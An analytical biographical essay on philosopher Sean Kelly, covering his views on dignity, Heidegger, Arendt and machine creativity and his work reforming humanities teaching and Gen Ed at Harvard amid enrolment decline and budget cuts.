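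In *From Redemption to Proper Dignity*, Kelly again asks what could save people from the danger of the present age, and considers three answers. The first is redemption, which literally means buying something back. Kelly thinks the Christian use of the word treats a free person as someone who owns herself, and that John Locke made this explicit when he wrote that every man has a property in his own person. Slavery is plainly wrong, but Kelly doubts that the alternative is for people to own themselves as they own a toaster.

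The second answer is authenticity, which many existentialists understood as being the author of one's own life. Kelly objects that this view replaces ownership with control. In Sartre's version, people are entirely responsible for who they are, and Kelly wonders whether anyone could bear that burden.

Kelly prefers the third answer, dignity, but not as Kant understood it. Kant said that people, unlike things, have a dignity that is beyond price. Kelly thinks Kant is still measuring people by the market, if only to say that their value is too high to measure. He also mentions the king in *The Little Prince*, who lives alone on his planet. Nobody would call the king's existence dignified, even though he isn't being used as a means to an end. Kelly suggests looking instead to artists, athletes and political revolutionaries, whose greatness does not depend only on doing their moral duty.

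Kelly admits that his example leaves out much of Kant, including the connection between dignity and autonomy. This omission matters because, for Kant, the king has dignity because he can govern himself by the moral law, even if he looks ridiculous on his throne. Kant's dignity is a status that everyone has, whereas Kelly's artists and athletes have achieved something that most people do not. If dignity is an achievement, Kelly will have to explain what protects people who never achieve it.

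The idea of this danger comes from Heidegger's later work on technology. Heidegger used "technology" to mean a way of understanding the world more than the machines themselves. In this understanding, everything is "standing reserve", a stock of material with no meaning of its own that people should use as efficiently as possible. In the second part of *Interview with Sean D. Kelly* (Blog of the APA, 2021), Kelly connects this with Heidegger's former student Hannah Arendt, who argued that the Nazi concentration camps were an experiment in destroying spontaneity, so that prisoners would become as predictable as Pavlov's dogs.

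Kelly interprets her even more strongly. He says that the Nazis degraded and killed prisoners in order to destroy their spontaneity. This is hard to believe of a camp like Treblinka, where the guards murdered most people within hours of their arrival and had no time to change them first.

Kelly is more persuasive on Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation trains. In Kelly's reading, Arendt called Eichmann's evil banal because Eichmann did what everyone around him was doing and took this to be good. Kelly sees a related danger in targeted advertising, which tries to make people's behaviour predictable, and in the assumption that a good life means optimal sleep and productive hours. But he says it would be "execrable" to equate the abuses of capitalism with the camps.

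Kelly proposes that freedom lies in a relation between people and their world. What matters in the world guides people's actions, but people also help to change what matters. Other animals respond to what their surroundings offer, but Kelly thinks only human beings help to change it.

This idea could give meta-poiesis part of the standard it lacked. It would be a reason to walk away from a movement that takes away people's part in deciding what matters, however exciting its rallies are. Kelly does not draw this conclusion in the interview, and if he did, he would have to explain why losing oneself in a football crowd is different.

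### Machines and creativity

Kelly has also written about whether machines can do what he values most in people. Kelly and Dreyfus (2011) responded in *Watson Still Can't Think* to the IBM program that had beaten two champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

Kelly argues this more fully in *A philosopher argues that an AI can’t be an artist* (MIT Technology Review, 2019). His main claim is that machines cannot be creative in the deepest sense, which means changing a community's idea of what is good, as Arnold Schoenberg did in music. He adds that this depends on our norms. People might come to call machines creative, but he thinks they would be denigrating themselves. This qualification makes his claim hard to refute, since he also says that nothing counts as creative until a community accepts it.

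Kelly argues that a machine cannot massively surpass human mathematicians. If experts can understand its proof, it has not massively surpassed them, and if they cannot, it has not produced a proof. He allowed that a machine whose proofs experts could follow might count as a creative mathematician, but he overlooked the possibility that machines could surpass people by finding such proofs much faster. In 2026 AI systems solved several long-open mathematical problems, some with proofs that experts could follow.

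In *2026 Summer Message from the Dean*, Kelly (2026) asks what generative AI will reveal about what people hope to be or fear becoming. He compares it with earlier imagined monsters, including Dante's Satan, who froze all movement, and Milton's Satan, a forerunner of modern autonomy. He is as critical of the inventor in *Frankenstein*, who refused to care for what he had made, as he is of the monster.

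## Changing how Harvard teaches the humanities

Kelly wrote that message to a division that had been losing students for twenty years. He had started trying to attract more students long before he became its dean, first in his own department.

### A department that grew

Kelly chaired Harvard's philosophy department from 2009 to 2015. When he arrived at Harvard in 2006, philosophy had about 30 concentrators, as Harvard calls its majors. By January 2025 it had almost 160, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Deans of Arts and Engineering on Plans and Priorities*.

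Kelly attributes "at least part of the success" to a change in the department's courses. The department had taught every concentrator as a future doctoral student. It then began to offer rigorous courses that taught the methods of philosophy through a topic students already found interesting, such as what makes a life meaningful.

He is right to be cautious, because the figures for 2006 and 2025 do not show how much of the growth came while he was chair. One of the department's best-known introductory courses, Gina Schouten's on sex, love and friendship, drew 120 students the first time she taught it, according to The Harvard Gazette's *Hooking first-years on the arts and humanities* (2025). But the course was still new in early 2025, and most of the growth must have happened by then. Samantha Matherne, who criticised Kelly's reading of Merleau-Ponty, attracted 80 students to a course on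 Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*, one of the hardest books in philosophy. Her students may have come for a good teacher or a famous book rather than a question from their own lives.

By 2013 Harvard had also begun to allow double concentrations, so a student could add philosophy to computer science, for example. This cannot be the whole explanation, because students could have added English or music in the same way, and the humanities as a whole kept shrinking. Kelly's account of the philosophy courses is a plausible guess at what drew students to philosophy in particular. Yearly figures that counted double concentrators separately would help test it.

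### *Mapping the Future*

Diana Sorensen, then dean of arts and humanities, started a project on the state of the humanities at Harvard that grew to involve 40 professors, according to Harvard Magazine's *How to reinvigorate the humanities at Harvard*. Kelly led one of its working groups with Homi Bhabha and James Simpson of the English department. In 2013 the group's ten members set out their findings in *The Teaching of the Arts and Humanities at Harvard College: Mapping the Future*.

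They found that the share of students concentrating in the humanities fell from 24% to 17% between 1954 and 2012, or from 36% to 20% if history is included. The share of incoming students who planned to study the humanities fell from 27% for the class of 2006 to 18% for the class of 2016.

Yale and Princeton had similar shares of humanities students, so the group rejected the view of many colleagues that the problem was peculiar to Harvard. Students on full financial aid chose the humanities almost as often as everyone else, so the group also rejected the colleagues' other explanation, that aid had brought in students who wanted more practical subjects.

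The group put more weight on the first year. Of the students who arrived planning to study the humanities, 57% chose another division, usually the social sciences. Only 19% of would-be social scientists switched. Students who chose a humanities concentration nearly always stayed in it and tended to be more satisfied than other students.

But in the group's data, 44% of would-be natural scientists changed division, again mostly to the social sciences. Weak introductory courses in the humanities cannot explain why these students left the sciences. Some would-be humanists and scientists may simply have discovered economics or psychology.

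The group nevertheless asked its colleagues to assume, as a thought experiment, that the solution lay with them. It wrote that humanities professors were still absorbed in the theoretical disputes of the 1980s and 1990s while undergraduates drifted away, and that their teaching had possibly become too specialised. It also saw "a kernel of truth" in conservative fears about left-leaning universities, because some students got the impression that they could not voice certain ideas in class. The group had much better evidence that students were leaving than that the teaching was the reason.

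It recommended broader courses for first-year students, a return to great works with a wider canon, and teaching shared with the professional schools. It also proposed that Harvard's president write to incoming students to tell them that their concentration need not decide their career.

Part of the text is close to Kelly's own philosophy, although he was one of ten contributors. The group argued that a culture's values change, that not every change is good, and that the humanities are where people work out which changes are good. As an example of the danger, they described Aristophanes' *Clouds*, in which a young man learns rhetoric and uses it to justify beating his father. The argument doesn't explain how to tell a good change from a bad one. Dreyfus and Kelly's account of meta-poiesis, the skill of knowing when to resist a shared mood, leaves a similar question open.

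A separate group, led by Julie Buckler and Shigehisa Kuriyama, proposed introductory courses called Frameworks, on the arts of listening, reading and looking. MacGregor's *Introductory Humanities Courses Aim To Fill Gap* described the first two, on looking and listening, which began that autumn.

Almost every arts and humanities department lost concentrators in autumn 2013, according to Harvard Magazine's *Innovation in humanities courses aims to reach larger numbers of students* (2014). This is not evidence against the Frameworks courses, because the second-year students choosing concentrations then had finished their first year before those courses existed. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard arts and sciences enrollment, faculty growth* put the recent peak at 1,104 concentrators in 2003–04, and the number fell by almost a third over the following decade.

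### The General Education review

Kelly next chaired a seven-member committee that the faculty set up in March 2014 to review Harvard's General Education programme, or Gen Ed. The programme required every undergraduate to take eight courses in different areas, about a quarter of their degree. After the first interviews, Kelly told Bernhard of The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, that students often did not understand the programme's goals.

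The committee met hundreds of students, teachers and administrators. In February 2015 it concluded in its *General Education Review Committee Interim Report* that the programme was "failing on a variety of fronts".

The committee thought Harvard had confused two kinds of requirement. Yale and Cornell have a distribution requirement, which means that students must take ordinary departmental courses in several fields. Columbia and Chicago require special courses built around an idea of what an educated person should think about. Harvard had such an idea, the art of living in a changing world, and the committee stressed that this idea did not assume a single account of the good life. Dreyfus and Kelly had taken the same position in *All Things Shining*. But about half of the 574 courses that counted towards Harvard's requirement were departmental, and professors had designed few of those with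 the idea in mind. Some professors did not know that their courses counted.

Students tended to look for Gen Ed courses with light work and high grades, and some professors had a reason to offer them. Arts and humanities departments supported their graduate students through teaching jobs, so a course that attracted more undergraduates could pay for more graduate students. Some professors told the committee that they had lowered the workload and promised high grades.

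In December 2015 the committee proposed separating the two kinds of requirement and keeping both, as Harvard Magazine's *Curriculum overhaul at Harvard College* (2015) explained. With small changes of name, this became the present system:

| Old requirement | New requirement |
|---|---|
| Aesthetic and interpretive understanding; culture and belief | Aesthetics and culture |
| Societies of the world; United States in the world | Histories, societies, individuals |
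| Science of living systems; science of the physical universe | Science and technology in society |
| Ethical reasoning | Ethics and civics |
| Empirical and mathematical reasoning | A course in quantitative reasoning with data |
| None | One departmental course in each of three areas: arts and humanities, social sciences, natural and applied sciences |

Students still had to take eight courses, but only the first four in the new list had to be Gen Ed courses.

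At the faculty meeting that month, a history professor objected that students could now graduate without studying the past. An arts professor asked whether preparing students for civic life should include a course on human difference and diversity. Kelly replied that Harvard offered courses on both and that advisers should tell students about them, but that trying to prescribe such subjects would be "chasing shadows". His answer was prudent, since the faculty had spent three years arguing over the previous programme. It was also odd, because the committee he chaired had defended general education as a way of deciding what educated people should think about.

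The faculty approved the programme on 1 March 2016. A late change allowed students to take up to half of the required courses pass-fail, which Diana Eck, a professor of religion, called "appalling", according to The Harvard Crimson (2016). The Harvard Crimson's *Student Leaders Surprised at Gen Ed Change* reported that student leaders supported the option but disliked learning of it at the last minute. The historian Andrew Gordon worried that the programme had no detailed budget. Michael Smith, the dean of the Faculty of Arts and Sciences (FAS), agreed that it needed resources but said he could not create them "from nothing".

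Harvard had planned to start the new Gen Ed program in autumn 2018, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard’s core curriculum* (2017). The Harvard Gazette's *Changes coming to Gen Ed* (2019) reported that it started a year later with 160 courses, many of them new. The change largely removed the confusion that Kelly's committee had found, but students were still tempted to look for easy courses, and the pass-fail option may have made that worse.

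### Dunster House and the deanship

In 2017 Kelly became faculty dean of Dunster House, a Harvard residence for older undergraduates. Harvard named his successors in January 2025, and he left the post that July because of his work as dean of arts and humanities. In June 2026 his Harvard website and a page of the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences still gave his old title.

Hopi Hoekstra, dean of the FAS, announced Kelly's appointment as dean of arts and humanities on 17 April 2024. According to Robinson and Shah's *Philosophy Professor Sean Kelly To Serve as Next Arts and Humanities Dean* (2024), several department chairs knew nothing about the decision while she was making it. Kelly replaced Robin Kelsey on 1 July and gave up the two courses he had planned for that autumn, one on existentialism and one on Heidegger.

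Kelly took over a division of fifteen departments during a dispute over a proposal to restructure language concentrations. Nakada and Pavikjevikj reported in The Harvard Crimson that some professors had attacked the proposal and wanted a say in any reorganisation under the next dean. The proposal came from a planning process in which Kelly had chaired the group on administrative support.

Kelly's main plan was to extend the philosophy department's approach to the whole division. About 12% of first-year students arrived with an interest in the arts and humanities, and about half of those changed their minds. He concluded that the introductory courses "don't grab our students". He blamed this partly on the disputes of the 1980s and 1990s over which works belonged in the canon. He said these disputes had broadened people's idea of a great work but had also made professors reluctant to call any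 text great, and that beginners could not tell what mattered in a field.

The older figures suggest another cause. In 2013 Kelly's working group had found that more than half of would-be humanists left the humanities, so the rate of loss had hardly changed. But the share of students who arrived planning to study the humanities fell from 27% of the class of 2006 to 18% of the class of 2016, and then to about 12%. If these surveys counted the same subjects, most of the decline began before students had taken any Harvard courses. Kelly also blames American high schools for neglecting the humanities. Better introductory courses could still keep more of the students who come, and might attract some who had planned to study something else.

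Kelly asked professors for course ideas, received nearly two dozen and chose ten. Nine of the courses were due to run in 2025–26, including one on Bob Dylan as a classic and one on migration in film and photography. John Hamilton, who had served on the 2013 working group, planned a course on the basic concepts of the "human sciences", such as metaphor, realism and consciousness.

The 2013 group had wanted to tell students more about careers, while Kelly wanted the new courses to show why the humanities are valuable in themselves. He said people can read *King Lear* to analyse tyranny or to explore what it means to be human, and he preferred the second reason. Students who worry about finding a job may also need to hear about careers. Kelly partly addressed this by creating an assistant dean post for Lauren Kaminsky, whose duties include career development and a review of concentrations, according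 to The Harvard Gazette's *Lauren Kaminsky named assistant dean for Arts & Humanities Education*.

He also hoped to bring creative and critical work together. Harvard employs painters and art critics, and film producers and film theorists, but Kelly thought separate master's programmes in the arts would isolate the artists. He preferred an undergraduate programme in which scholars and artists learned from one another, perhaps starting with theatre, dance and media. One of the new courses, Reading for Fiction Writers, was a small step in this direction. The creative-writing lecturers Laura van den Berg and Neel Mukherjee designed it to teach close reading and writing together.

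### Less money, more students

In March 2025, eight months after Kelly became dean, the FAS paused faculty and staff hiring (Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences, *Navigating Uncertainty*, 2025). The Trump administration then froze more than $2.7 billion in federal funding to Harvard, and Congress raised the tax on its endowment income from 1.4% to 8%. At the end of Kelly's first year, Catherine Jeon reported in The Harvard Crimson that he was making small changes while some of his larger plans were on hold.

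That August, Kelly's division told its department heads to cut about $1.95 million from non-staff spending, according to Mao, Paulus and Srivastava in *Harvard Arts and Humanities Division Implements $1.95 Million Cut*. The cut was only about 0.1 per cent of the FAS budget, but professors in the science and social science divisions had not yet heard of similar targets for their own divisions.

The FAS made deeper cuts to graduate admissions, reducing new doctoral places in the arts and humanities by 60% for two years, as Daily Nous' *Harvard Cuts PhD Admissions* (2025) reported. Philosophy, which usually admitted five or six students a year, could admit four in total over the two years. The sciences first faced a cut of 75%, which the FAS reduced to 50% after professors protested, according to Harvard Magazine's *FAS Cuts Science Ph.D. Admissions By Half*. In Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences'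 *Updates on FAS Finances and Workforce Planning* (2025), Hoekstra defended long-term savings by pointing to a structural deficit of about $350 million, or 20% of the annual budget.

These savings threaten Kelly's plan, because popular introductory courses need many teachers. His Gen Ed committee had recommended discussion groups of no more than 14 students. Schouten's course of 120 students would need nine such groups, which graduate students usually lead. In his summer 2026 message, Kelly also reported a cut to the budget for non-tenure-track faculty. Lecturers were due to teach three of the nine new courses.

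The FAS began a wider reorganisation in the summer of 2026. It started to lay off staff, reportedly as many as a quarter of them, and planned for groups of departments to share administrators, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard’s Faculty of Arts and Sciences Begins an Overhaul* (2026). An organiser for the clerical workers' union called the plan "oversimplified", and the sociologist Mary Waters said staff did complicated work that nobody could put on a checklist. Kelly had written earlier that summer that he hoped the division would come out stronger, but that he would not pretend the process was easy. He also reported millions of dollars in new gifts for professorships, graduate fellowships and other projects.

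According to Kelly, enrolment in arts and humanities courses fell by 17.5% between 2005–06 and 2024–25, and the number of concentrators fell by 40%. Philosophy grew about fivefold over nearly the same period, so the rest of the division must have lost more than 40% of its concentrators. But Kelly wrote that the division's share of all undergraduate enrolment rose "considerably" in 2025–26, though Harvard was still compiling the figures.

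Kelly gave the new courses much of the credit. They probably helped, but the division had also changed or considered changing the requirements for some concentrations. Its share could also have risen partly because other divisions lost students. Kelly had said that attracting concentrators was not his main goal, so more people taking one humanities course would still be a success by his own standard. The first-year students who took the new courses in 2025–26 were due to choose their concentrations in autumn 2026.
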